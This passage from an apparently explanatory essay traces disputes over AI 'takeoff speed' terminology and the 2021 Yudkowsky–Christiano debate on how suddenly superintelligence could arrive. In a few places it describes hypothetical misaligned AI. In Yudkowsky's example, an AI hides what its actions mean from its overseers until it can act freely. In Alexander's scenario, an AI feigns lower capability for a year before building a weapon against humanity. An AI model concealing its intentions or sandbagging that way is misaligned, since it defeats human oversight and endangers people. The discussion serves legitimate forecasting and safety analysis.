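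So this part of the dispute was mostly verbal, and both claims can be true when restated without the word "sooner". Christiano's becomes "AI will have large effects before superintelligence arrives", and Yudkowsky's becomes "on your view, AI's large effects will come further in the future than on mine".

### Do slow takeoffs come later?

Yudkowsky also assumes in his objection that slow takeoffs are "usually" late, but there are reasons to expect the reverse.

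The best-known argument for this claim is in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a 2024 post by the LessWrong writer Raemon. In a smooth takeoff, people use the AI they have at each stage to build better AI. In a sharp one, they tend not to apply AI seriously to AI research until near the end, so most of the work goes at human speed. Raemon therefore weakly expected a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time on average.

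Suppose that superintelligence requires twenty years of research at the human pace, beginning in 2030. If AI contributes nothing until the end, superintelligence arrives in 2050. If AI doubles the pace of research in 2035 and doubles it again in 2040, the laboratories complete five years' worth of work by 2035 and fifteen by 2040. The remaining five years' worth takes fifteen months at four times the human pace, so superintelligence arrives in the spring of 2041, almost nine years sooner than without the gradual speedup.

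Tom Davidson built this effect into a quantitative model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), the Open Philanthropy report that measures takeoff as the time from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100 percent. The model forecasts AGI earlier when it includes the work done by systems that fall short of AGI.

The example works because both paths require the same amount of research. Yudkowsky would not accept that. He thought a fast takeoff was possible because there might be some compact key to general intelligence, in which case the fast path requires much less research. Raemon and Yudkowsky could both be right about the mechanisms they describe, since the date depends on both how much research is needed and how much of it AI does, but neither estimated which matters more.

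Ajeya Cotra is closer to Yudkowsky on this point. Her 2026 post on takeoff speeds, first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, compares fast and slow views by assuming under both that AI automates all the intellectual work of science in mid-2028. She warns in a footnote that this assumption is artificial, because someone who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect that milestone later. She adds that the longer wait would leave more time for progress to speed up beforehand, which is roughly Christiano's point about the period before the milestone.

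Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also linked timelines and takeoff speed, but with the date affecting the speed. He wrote that, of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) tries to reconstruct the reasoning, though its authors don't fully accept it. One reason concerns compute overhang, the existing computing power that a new AI method could use at once. If developers hold back while chips keep improving, they may later be able to scale up a system very suddenly. Building sooner uses up the overhang, so progress is more gradual when it matters most. The post also argues that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, since safety researchers would have powerful systems to study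 and governments would have something definite to regulate.

One commenter replied that a company can't just choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mainly on the technology, and about all a company can reliably do is make everything happen earlier. Another objected to the post's graph, in which the slow and fast curves reach the same level of capability at the same time. This commenter pointed out that tools such as Codex and GPT-4 were already speeding up AI research, so the slow curve should reach that level first. Yudkowsky had also objected to the curves ending at the same point, but he wanted the slow curve to get there later.

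Anyone who thinks a slow takeoff is one that happens a long time from now will see a contradiction in Altman's advice about "short timelines and slow takeoff." At least one reader of the 2023 post misunderstood the terms, taking "short timelines" to describe the speed of takeoff and "slow" to describe its smoothness. The authors had in mind how long until takeoff, how long takeoff lasts, and how smoothly capabilities rise during it. The reader admitted to being even more confused than they had thought, and suggested spelling out all three.

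### "A terrible term"

People objected to the name from the start. One commenter on the 2018 essay said it was somewhat misleading to call Christiano's scenario slow, because the word suggests science fiction in which human-level robots have existed for decades and society has had plenty of time to adapt. Another said that talk of a slow takeoff usually came with a vague sense that existing institutions would handle it. AI Impacts said that Bostrom's categories, which class a transition of a few years as moderate rather than slow, seemed to match common usage.

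Scott Alexander, who had used "slow takeoff" himself, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) that Davidson also dislikes the term and considers it a misnomer. Alexander compares Davidson's forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly lower than the one before but the descent would still be fast and terrifying.

Raemon had been suggesting alternatives for years by the time he wrote his post. He had given up on an earlier draft because he couldn't decide between "smooth/sharp" and "hard/soft", but this time he said he would accept either pair. He thought "continuous/discontinuous" was fine too, but had too many syllables to catch on. His main worry was that policymakers would misread "slow", and he offered to bet money that this would have real consequences, if somebody could work out the terms.

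He gave no example of an official who had made the mistake, but officials could plausibly make it, since people who discuss AI as a hobby or for a living easily do. Raemon makes it in his own post, equating a takeoff that takes longer in calendar time with what people now call long timelines. A takeoff that lasts ten years could begin tomorrow. One commenter was surprised that anybody would confuse the two, and listed all four combinations of short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoff.

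Another commenter defended the old terms, arguing that speed is the slope of the curve, regardless of when it reaches the top. If you drive from Los Angeles to New York on Monday and a friend flies there on Friday, you may well arrive first, but nobody would say that the flight was slower.

In reply, someone imagined a friend calling to ask how soon you can be in New York. If you answered that the fastest flight arrives at five and the slowest at two, the friend would be baffled. Most people hear about takeoff in conversations about how soon AI will come, so they hear "fast" as "soon". The defender answered that takeoff is more like bringing an ice cream cake to a party, where you care about the time on the road because the cake is melting, but conceded that the terminology was probably bad.

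The flight example is a good answer to anyone who confuses speed with timelines, but it doesn't quite capture what Christiano means. He calls a takeoff slow if the world passes through an intermediate stage of rapid growth before the most extreme growth begins. A curve can therefore be very steep at the end and still count as slow, like the slow curve in the table.

Some commenters wanted to replace the adjectives with lengths of time. One pointed out that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and preferred to name a starting point, an end point and the time between them. This commenter cared most about the period from when senior government officials realize what is coming to when a group of AI systems could take over the world if they wanted to. Another suggested naming the unit, as in "days-long takeoff" or "months-long takeoff".

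Davidson's report already works this way, giving probabilities for how long takeoff lasts rather than when it happens. If AGI arrives by 2100, he gives about a 10 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than three months, 25 percent that it lasts less than a year, 50 percent less than three years, and 80 percent less than ten. He stresses that these figures are not robust.

A unit of time leaves out the shape of the curve, however. A months-long takeoff could begin in a world where output has been growing by 50 percent a year or in one that looks like 2018, and Christiano's essay was about the difference between those two worlds. Calendar time can also be a poor guide to how much happens. In the slow curve in the table, output doubles about thirteen times in the nine years from 2031 to 2039, which would take about three hundred years at 3 percent annual growth. In a comment on the 2018 essay,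 a reader proposed measuring both a project's lead and the time available for safety work in economic doublings as well as calendar time, and Christiano agreed that this would help.

The defender of the old words also suspected that people were confused about the concepts themselves, and that new names wouldn't help much. Another exchange in the same thread supports this. A commenter objected that "smooth" and "sharp" missed the most important quantity, the time between the first AI useful enough to transform the world and the first AI far beyond humans in general. Someone replied that "smooth takeoff" and "long timelines" together seemed to cover it.

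The first commenter answered with a counterexample. Suppose that AI improves only by using more computing power, that a transformative system takes 3 × 10³³ operations to train, and that superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Both might be decades away, but once developers could afford the first, they might be able to afford the second within a year. The takeoff would be smooth and short, but the timelines would be long. Even with the new vocabulary, the person who replied had confused the length of takeoff with its date. Someone in the thread suggested that the problem was that the words "takeoff" and "timelines" are so similar.

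The proposed words also have problems. One commenter thought that "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" suggest a takeoff that ordinary people could follow and control, which may not be true. Another said that "smooth" and "sharp" were already mixed up with separate arguments about how predictably language models improve as they grow. "Hard" and "soft" bring back the question of whether one project outpaces the world, which people had argued over since 2008. A few commenters proposed words for the mechanism instead, such as "integrated" for AI progress that runs through the whole economy and "isolated" for progress inside one system. Those are clearer, but they describe a theory of how takeoff works, so people who doubt the theory can't easily use them.

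A later comment on the post suggested describing takeoff as "rapid" or "gradual" and its onset as "soon" or "late". These terms would have prevented most of the confusion with timelines, but "rapid" could still mean either short or abrupt. The same commenter also suggested saying "slow doubling before faster doubling", which is clumsy but hard to misunderstand.

### The terms in 2025 and 2026

None of these proposals has replaced the old terms. *Foom and Doom 1*, from 2025, uses the oldest term in the debate for one side and calls the other the "smooth-takeoff view", which is close to what Raemon proposed. Cotra's post still uses "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff", though she puts "slow" in quotation marks.

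Raemon's words wouldn't straightforwardly replace the ones in Cotra's post, because the fast takeoff she describes is sharp on one measure and smooth on another. In that view, physical technology hardly speeds up at first and then advances by centuries within months or less. But she says that a graph of the AI systems' cognitive abilities would rise rapidly and smoothly from 2026 to 2029.

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, separates takeoff speed from timelines and limits takeoff speed to what happens after transformative AI arrives. It also notes that people often use "slow" and "soft" interchangeably. Separating speed from timelines should keep students from taking "slow" to mean "far away", but the textbook's definitions fit Christiano's essay badly. He was mainly concerned with what happens *before* powerful AGI, a period the textbook would count as part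 of timelines.

Both meanings appeared in a forum discussion about eight years after the essay. One participant said people used to think of takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence, but that it had now begun under quite different conditions, with AI already better than most people in some areas and making programmers and mathematicians more productive. Another participant, using Christiano's definition, replied that takeoff had not started because world output had shown no sign of doubling in four years. They added that if powerful AI arrived within a few years, with the world still so little changed, the takeoff would be fast in Christiano's sense. The first participant was describing AI's abilities and the second its effect on the economy, and neither denied the other's facts.

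## Yudkowsky and Christiano in September 2021

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky spent more than four hours on the chat platform Discord quoting passages from "Takeoff speeds" and typing his reactions. His objection to "sooner" was one of the first. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, had asked him to respond to the essay. Christiano joined at 10:15 that evening, and the two argued until after midnight. They continued over the following weeks with others, including Ajeya Cotra, and MIRI published the transcripts.

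In his April 2022 summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander called the chat "kind of disappointing" because the two men spent most of it trying to work out where they differed. Although this made for a poor debate, the chat is a very good record of their failure to understand each other.

Christiano had written that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre AI might come only a month earlier, or possibly an hour, whereas Christiano was thinking of years. Yudkowsky's comparison was with humans, who took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time by evolution's standards. Both could accept Christiano's sentence because "before" left the length of the gap open, so it didn't help them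 identify where they disagreed.

### The phrases they stumbled over

Christiano described a "fast takeoff" in which growth jumps to 3,000 percent a year, and he meant it to represent what people like Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky didn't recognize it as his own view, because he expected everyone to die before output grew that fast.

Yudkowsky suggested a way to make Christiano's definition fit. If an AI that consumes the solar system within a few days counts as the first doubling of output within a year, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. This gave them a claim to disagree about, so the phrase was no longer a problem. But near midnight Yudkowsky said that caring about GDP still felt "pretty alien" to him, and that all the talk about it was probably concealing an important crux.

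Replacing the vague word "crazy" with sums of money also uncovered a real disagreement. Christiano had predicted that crazy things would be happening before anyone built AGI. Yudkowsky could imagine things feeling crazy within the AI field, with people privately and nervously wondering whether he had been right. Christiano meant hundreds of billions of dollars of spending at Google on automating AI research, and chip factories expanding so fast that they drive up the price of everything they need. He thought AI revenues would probably be in the trillions by then. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

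Christiano also described an intermediate milestone, an AI system that makes humans and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a narrow program designed a better chip layout and researchers using that chip wrote a paper in one month instead of two, or whether the entire field, including journal editors, had to move twice as fast. Christiano said he meant the output of the whole field, including its actual bottlenecks. He said AI might take another six months to double the speed of research again, and then three months for the next doubling.

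That answer also led Christiano to say how he could be wrong. The milestone would never arrive if human gatekeepers held up research forever. He also thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day became willing.

Yudkowsky and Christiano made no progress in discussing the phrase "roughly as fast as the humans". Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it makes progress about as fast as they do. If humans take a year to double what AI can do, he saw no reason why AI should overtake them only once it can do the same in ten seconds, because a much slower AI would already have taken the lead. He thought culture likewise overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

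Yudkowsky doubted that this had a short translation into his own "native language". He asked exactly when in prehistory hominid intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. He had a rough feeling that the field moved faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but he couldn't say what had moved. Christiano offered two measures: how fast the computing power needed for a given task falls, and how fast results improve for a fixed investment. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to know but not obviously relevant to anything important.

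Yudkowsky doubted that the quantity behind the phrase existed in any useful form, so no definition could have settled this disagreement. Christiano granted that someone who rejects the idea of how fast the AI community makes progress will struggle to say what it means to automate that progress. He suggested that the hard part might be combining many separate tasks into one measure that people care about, and Yudkowsky partly agreed.

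Yudkowsky and Christiano defined "AGI tech" differently. Yudkowsky meant whatever technology ends the world when scaled up far enough, and he took Christiano to be predicting that this technology would attract trillions of dollars. Christiano said the term should at least include using AI to automate AI research, regardless of what Yudkowsky stipulated about the end of the world. Yudkowsky replied that if automating research isn't the path to disaster, it doesn't matter how much money goes into it. Christiano thought the technology that automates research was unlikely to differ from the technology that leads to disaster. He said "it's all the same stuff", since a technique that helps with general problem solving should also help with everything else people do with machine learning. The exchange clarified what each meant by the phrase, but they still disagreed about the technology.

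The last phrase was "AI will be doing all of the AI R&D". To Yudkowsky this sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, and so never happens, though he didn't want to be very definite before he understood what it meant. Christiano said that was how he had understood Yudkowsky's position. He himself claimed that AI would *gradually* automate AI research before the end. The word "all" had obscured the question they cared about, which was how much of the research AI would do while people were still around.

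### Similar years before the end

Christiano had assumed that anyone who expects AI to end the world without warning should also expect smaller surprises along the way. On this view, he said, products worth $100 billion a year should also be appearing out of nowhere.

Yudkowsky didn't think this followed, because selling things usually requires permission. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day but had to wait years for permission to sell it. In his example, the company that ends the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but everyone would be dead a few years before regulators would have approved it. He considered Bitcoin an exception, because it had avoided regulation long enough to become enormous. Christiano answered that he expected people to be able to build factories, solar panels, robots, power lines and semiconductors, among other things.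 He thought some places might refuse to build them, but found it improbable that the whole world would.

Just before midnight, Christiano said his main update from the conversation was that Yudkowsky didn't really predict that someone would come out of nowhere with a model that earns a lot of money, even if they could do so with one that ends the world. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky thought regulation and general sluggishness would prevent such earnings. Christiano added that this removed many of their easily testable differences, because revenue had been the only general way to tell whether an AI system was a big deal.

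Alexander calls this disagreement "contingent", meaning that it depends on how governments behave rather than on how AI works. He describes another of the same kind. Suppose an AI has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months, and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to pretend to be less capable for a year. Growth then looks lower than expected for that year, followed by a sudden foom, even though the AI's ability rose smoothly throughout. So Yudkowsky could have accepted everything Christiano believed about the technology and still expected very little change in the economic graphs.

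They also found an observation that would favor Christiano's view. He proposed that world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year before AI killed everyone, which he considered very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a year of recovery after a pandemic. But if the growth clearly came from AI spreading through the economy, he said, it would sound like the beginning of Christiano's prophecy coming true. It would fit Christiano's view much better than his own, though he didn't rule it out, since ordinary machine learning might spread to enough industries to produce that much growth before anyone built AGI. They couldn't find a matching observation for Yudkowsky that night, because most of what he predicted with confidence would happen only at the very end.

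On 21 September, Cotra questioned whether regulation would matter so much. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips, and no regulator had stopped it. She said plenty of growth could happen in manufacturing, logistics and chip design, which don't serve consumers directly. Yudkowsky still doubted that even ten times as many programmers would raise world output by much. But he said that if AI improved the whole cycle of making chips, and nothing else slowed that cycle, the improvement would matter more to a foom than he usually assumed.

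Some of the remaining disagreement came from timelines. Yudkowsky asked whether the forecast would change if all hell broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that if this meant a Dyson sphere (a structure built around a star to capture its energy), and not just that things felt crazy, his prediction would be wrong and some of its assumptions would have failed. He later commented that if powerful AI arrived within ten years, he would still expect a more gradual change than Yudkowsky did. But it would be very fast, perhaps taking about a year, with no time for AI to have broad effects first. In his essay, he had already put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30 percent.

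Cotra wondered whether Yudkowsky expected AI technology itself to be much jumpier than Christiano did. Yudkowsky had said that AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours, but that it might also take a couple of years. "A couple years is basically what Paul believes," she said.

### Chimpanzees, elephants and the core of generality

When Christiano described his main update, Yudkowsky replied that there were reasons besides regulation to expect no warning. The AI that ends the world might be the first to have "the real core of generality", or the first to keep improving as people give it more computing power. Christiano agreed that this was the real disagreement, and thought these models were "bonkers".

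A core of generality would be a fairly compact set of mental abilities that works on almost any problem once a mind has it. Yudkowsky takes the existence of humans as evidence that there is such a core. Christiano had explained the gap between chimpanzees and humans by saying that evolution hadn't selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are useless because their intelligence isn't general. To build a nuclear plant, a species has to master physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which its ancestors needed, and natural selection can't train an animal separately for each. Humans built nuclear plants with brains that evolution had selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans.

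The next step of the argument is that evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so the changes that turned an animal much like a chimpanzee into a human can't have been very large. It must therefore be possible to make a small change to a mind and gain a huge range of abilities all at once.

This is good evidence that such changes are possible. It is weaker evidence about whether AI developers will come upon one suddenly. Yudkowsky accepted that people who aim for generality should see a somewhat different curve from the one evolution produced. GPT-3 and MuZero (a DeepMind program that taught itself board games and Atari games) already had a strange, shallow generality that no animal ever had. But he didn't think anyone could infer from this that AI would first go through a stage with most of the human range and a tenth of the human impact.

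Alexander tries to quantify the comparison. The number of neurons grew roughly fourfold from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second step produced a species that could take over the world. That step took about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the economy, so going from there to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Alexander calls the comparison very forced, and Christiano eventually persuaded him not to give the chimpanzees much weight. He compares them to a company that has brilliant products but forgot to hire any salespeople. Its sales will shoot up once it hires some, but a company that cares about profit would never have been in that position.

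On 21 September Cotra asked Yudkowsky how much of his view depended on humans having better mental software than chimpanzees, and not just bigger brains. He replied that if size were what mattered, elephants should have become intelligent before humans, since their brains weigh three or four times as much. He said large dinosaurs should have done so even earlier, because a big brain uses a smaller share of a big animal's energy.

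Christiano and Cotra thought that elephants had far fewer connections between their neurons. Christiano also pointed to birds, which are clever despite their tiny brains. Primates never evolved such small, efficient brains, so he concluded that evolution doesn't produce everything that would be useful. He thought humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in having more of what primates had already been acquiring. Extrapolating from how intelligence varies with brain size among people, he estimated that a chimpanzee would be about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, not smaller versions of normal ones.

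Cotra then noticed that they were answering different questions. The examples of elephants and dinosaurs were evidence for a major improvement in mental software between dinosaurs and humans, but she had asked about the much shorter period between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky said his view didn't require a major innovation there in the same way, and apologized for misreading her. He thought that 95 percent of what made humans special should already have been present in their last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Christiano admitted that by "size" he might also mean improvements in software that tend to accompany it.

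Yudkowsky tried to find the remaining difference by counting. What if there were 27 important changes between that ancestor and humans, and 243 further back? Christiano had no objection, and Yudkowsky wrote that he was again confused about what their cruxes were. (Christiano then decided that 27 changes as big as he had in mind weren't plausible after all.)

The same thing happened when they turned from brains to language models. Christiano didn't think GPT-3 was missing any core. He expected its successors to "gracefully glide up" to a human-level system that could improve itself, as developers made them larger and adjusted the details. Yudkowsky expected reaching such a system to take at least one big design change.

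Christiano listed possible changes, and Yudkowsky said whether each was big. He counted layers that solve optimization problems internally as big, for example, but not reusing the same weights across layers, given a particular starting design. Christiano observed that, by this standard, the field was already making more than one big change a year. Predicting that AI would need a "big change" therefore didn't distinguish their views, and they had to ask how much a change would improve AI.

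On 24 September Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky thought he would easily win on that point, and asked about the transformer, the design behind the GPT models. Christiano looked up the original paper and read it as showing gains of about a hundredfold for English-to-German translation and tenfold for English-to-French. Somebody later reworked the paper's figures and got anything from no gain to more than three hundredfold, depending on the method. Christiano counted his own reading as evidence against his view, but he did not expect gains that large to continue, while Yudkowsky expected more of them. They really disagreed about this, but the question is much narrower than whether there is a core of generality.

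### Earlier systems and the Wright Flyer

Christiano's main claim about precursors was that earlier systems would already be able to do practically the same thing as whatever AI ends the world. Much of Yudkowsky's commentary attacked a slightly different claim, that an earlier system with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the impact. He gave the counterexamples that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees, despite their similarity to humans, have never got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

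These examples show that a prototype can have most of a technology's parts and almost none of its effect. But when Yudkowsky asked him directly, Christiano said he had no strong view about prototypes that contain 90 percent of the technology. He cared about earlier systems with most of the *ability*, however their designers achieved it. The word "precursor" had referred to both kinds of system.

Yudkowsky also argued that a small gain in an AI's ability can completely change its behavior. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what its actions mean from the people in charge of it will probably do nothing suspicious, since it doesn't want to get caught. If it could hide the last 5 percent too, it would be free to act.

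The Wright Flyer is a harder case for Christiano, because no earlier aeroplane had most of its ability. Yudkowsky said that the Wright brothers' prototypes didn't fly at all, rather than flying 80 percent slower. He imagined AGI arriving like that, as a "weird powerful prototype" that just happens one day. Historians could always fit the Flyer into a grand story about travel afterwards, but people alive at the time couldn't have used that story to predict it.

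Christiano accepted that the first flight was sudden but denied that it was important. Engineers had to make the aeroplane much better before it was worth anything to most people, which was also why so few people had been working on it. Cotra explained that Christiano expected smooth progress only on measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Almost nobody in 1903 was competing to fly higher. She said that, on his view, AI had already had its equivalent of the first flight, which wasn't a big deal either.

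So they agreed about the Flyer and disagreed about how good the first real AGI will be. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, argued that this depends on the technology, so the first AGI might be formidable even though the first aeroplane was feeble. Readers had the same argument using steam engines as the example. One suggested that Yudkowsky thinks of AGI as a locomotive with a missing piston, which goes only as fast as people can push it until somebody fits the part. Another replied that real steam engines improved over generations, from crude pumps to Watt's engine, and that the early ones were too weak to move their own weight.

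Carl Shulman, who had argued with Hanson in 2008, accepted that AI could speed up its own development dramatically, but he thought feedback from AI to better chips and software was enough to explain this. Anyone who also expects a huge leap from a single new algorithm, just as that feedback begins, is assuming what he called a "separate, additional miracle".

Yudkowsky and Christiano stated their disagreement most precisely on 21 September, when Christiano proposed measuring how long an AI system would take to foom, meaning here to improve itself into a superintelligence without human help. He expected this time to fall smoothly, perhaps halving every year. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that needs two years will come before one that needs two hours, but questioned whether it would come more than two years earlier.

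In the example below, the first column of times follows Christiano's guess, and the second has a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

| Best AI system built in | Time to foom, halving every year | Time to foom, with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 16 years | Never |
| 2031 | 8 years | Never |
| 2032 | 4 years | Never |
| 2033 | 2 years | Never |
| 2034 | 1 year | Never |
| 2035 | 6 months | 1 week |

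Superintelligence arrives in 2035 in both scenarios. If the time an AI needs to reach it halves every year, the 2033 system gets there in two years and the 2034 system in one. A two-hour foom would take about thirteen more halvings after 2033, so nobody would build an AI capable of it until 2046, eleven years after superintelligence had already arrived. This is why Christiano said there was "no way" that the first foom would take two hours. If there is a threshold instead, no system before 2035 could ever reach superintelligence by working on itself, and then one does it in a week.

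Cotra said that at some point the time to foom drops from infinity to a finite number, and she took Yudkowsky to expect that number to be small and Christiano to expect it to be large. Christiano said this was probably the main important disagreement. Their positions weren't quite symmetrical, because Christiano ruled out a two-hour foom, whereas Cotra summarized Yudkowsky's position on everything from two hours to two years as "who knows".

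Christiano's curve may also be hard to observe in practice. He said that nobody was building a system that could improve itself on its own, because it would be a big engineering project and the result would be uselessly slow. In the example, people might therefore never have the systems from the early 2030s improve themselves on their own. They would then have to judge how close they were from how much AI was contributing to ordinary research.

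### Who else has invested?

Christiano expected companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI by the time it becomes decisive. In 2021 he put AI research at roughly $10 billion a year and hardware research at about $100 billion. A small team can leap ahead in a neglected area, as DeepMind did with Go, but he thought this would get much harder once the whole industry was seeking the same improvements. He conceded that his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to a trillion dollars in a single year.

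Yudkowsky thought all this money could be in the wrong place. The decisive prototype might come from what he called a "weird outskirt" of the field, where somebody spends a billion dollars before anyone else has spent a hundred million. In 1903 the world was spending far more on other ways to travel than the Wright brothers spent on their plane, but this didn't affect whether it flew.

The day after the chat, Yudkowsky connected this to the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", an important truth that people could know but few do. He read the essay as assuming that no such secrets would be left on the way to AGI, so every promising approach would be common knowledge and several rich competitors would already be pursuing it. He could imagine such a world, and he even thought AGI might arrive in the middle of a gold rush. But he didn't think anyone could know this in advance, and it wasn't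 how he remembered most technologies arriving.

Christiano made a weaker claim than that. He later described his side as two generalizations, that doing anything usually takes a lot of work and that more people usually work on things with bigger returns. They imply that valuable secrets are rare in a crowded industry, but don't rule them out. He and Yudkowsky roughly agreed on what would count as evidence, though they agreed on little else that month. Yudkowsky said an investment of more than $50 billion in one AGI project would look at least a little more like Christiano's world than his own, and $10 trillion would look a lot more like it.

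A reader pointed out that Christiano's argument depends on where one draws the boundary of a "field". Start-ups regularly beat large companies at things those companies would have paid a fortune to do first. If a defender of Christiano replies that the start-up was working in a small field of its own, the first AGI project might be too, and the trillions spent in neighboring fields wouldn't prevent a surprise. Christiano's prediction needs a definition of "field" that people can apply before they know who won.

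### Innovation and industry

On 21 September Yudkowsky suggested that a basic disagreement between them was whether AGI is more like an innovation or more like a performance measure for a whole industry. He said innovations happen on a particular day, while industries tend to produce smooth graphs because thousands of people are making small improvements. Christiano accepted the description but thought that innovations start small and have become industries by the time they have a big impact. He saw deep learning as a textbook case.

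These labels are more useful than "fast" and "slow" because they identify what each man focused on. They also explain why the historical examples settled so little. Alexander calls the exchange of examples "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers, Christiano cited the Industrial Revolution, ships and chess programs, and somebody can nearly always find another analogy. Bensinger didn't see why the history of ship sizes should bear on whether a powerful new algorithm exists. Cotra answered that nobody was claiming that AI resembles a ship. The survey of past technologies was meant to find out how often a clever idea hugely improves something people are already spending heavily on, and that question applies to AI as well.

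The participants had their own explanations for the difficulty. Yudkowsky told Christiano early in the chat, "You think in a different language than I do." He noticed that each of them believed the present world looked much as he would expect from his theory, so each kept waiting for the other to make the strange prediction. Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying reality had surprised people like Christiano, yet wouldn't name something they could bet on. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, thought both sides had trouble using each other's models. When they tried, they got absurd predictions and concluded that the model was absurd. This seems right, and Yudkowsky's questions about journal editors are a good example.

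Alexander mostly sided with Christiano. He thought Yudkowsky had to assume that AI would first help a little with research, then provide no additional help even as it improved, and then become superintelligent. Alexander saw no particular evidence for such a specific prediction. He also doubted that only a fully general AI could do most of the work of AI research, since interns do much of the work in some laboratories but still need a brilliant professor for the rest.

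His verdict on the debate was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 69 percent chance to a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, but this had fallen by about 4 points after the debate. In a small reader survey, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky). Both figures show whom readers found convincing, and some of those readers may have changed their minds only about what Yudkowsky had been saying.

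## Whether continuous progress can contain a sudden change

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) often argued as if one of them had to be wrong about whether progress is continuous. A commenter on the second transcript was frustrated that Christiano seemed to be yelling "we should model continuous changes!" and Yudkowsky "we should model discrete events!", as if each of these refuted the other. The commenter pointed out that a continuous process can contain an event. If you heat a pan of water steadily, its temperature rises to the boiling point, then suddenly stops rising as the water turns to steam, although the heat supply hasn't changed.

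### Three meanings of "continuous"

In mathematics, a curve is continuous if, roughly, you could draw it without lifting your pen. Critics of the phrase "continuous takeoff" objected that a continuous curve can still rise almost vertically, and some of them preferred "gradual" or "incremental". For example, an AI's progress would be continuous even if it went from the level of a mouse to superintelligence in one second, as long as it passed through every level in between.

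Even on the gradual view, progress comes in steps, since developers release one system after another. The post *continuous takeoff is a bad name* describes both Yudkowsky and Christiano as expecting separate improvements at random times, with Yudkowsky expecting rare, large ones and Christiano expecting frequent, small ones. If AI became a thousand times better over ten years, the gain could come from about a hundred improvements of 7 percent each or from two improvements of 32-fold each. Both graphs would have steps, but the one with a hundred small steps would look smooth from a distance.

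People who argue about takeoff usually use "continuous" to mean that progress stays on trend. Katja Grace, who measures discontinuities in years of earlier progress, has said that when she talks about them she is usually thinking of one system doing much better than the one before it. In a reply quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, she added that a jump during the training of a single system matters only if it makes the finished system discontinuously better than its predecessor. A model that suddenly learns to multiply halfway through training would not count as a discontinuity if last year's model could already multiply.

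Whether progress is on trend also depends on what one measures. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard chess rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds.

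Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year, but which people can measure only vaguely. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper about progress on a benchmark in a third-tier journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. The second of these years begins less than two and a half years after the first, and the rate of improvement never changes. Historians who later found the right measure would see a steady trend that nobody at the time could have used.

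Whether progress looks continuous also depends on how time is measured. Alexander quotes an old objection of Yudkowsky's to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer chips to keep improving at the same pace even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky imagined minds that run a million times as fast as ours and so do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If developing chips took only thinking, a generation that takes people 18 months would take these minds about 47 seconds. Progress would stay exactly on trend per year of thinking but be far above the trend per calendar year. In practice, developing chips takes more than thinking, and Alexander notes that other limits would soon dominate.

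A continuous process can still finish before people have time to react, although the word "continuous" can suggest otherwise. The post *gunpowder as metaphor for ai* (2023) compares a fuse with an M80, a powerful firecracker. Someone can stamp out a burning fuse with some effort. The powder in the firecracker also burns continuously, if you look at a short enough timescale, but it finishes before anybody can intervene. The post likens the language models of late 2023 to the fuse.

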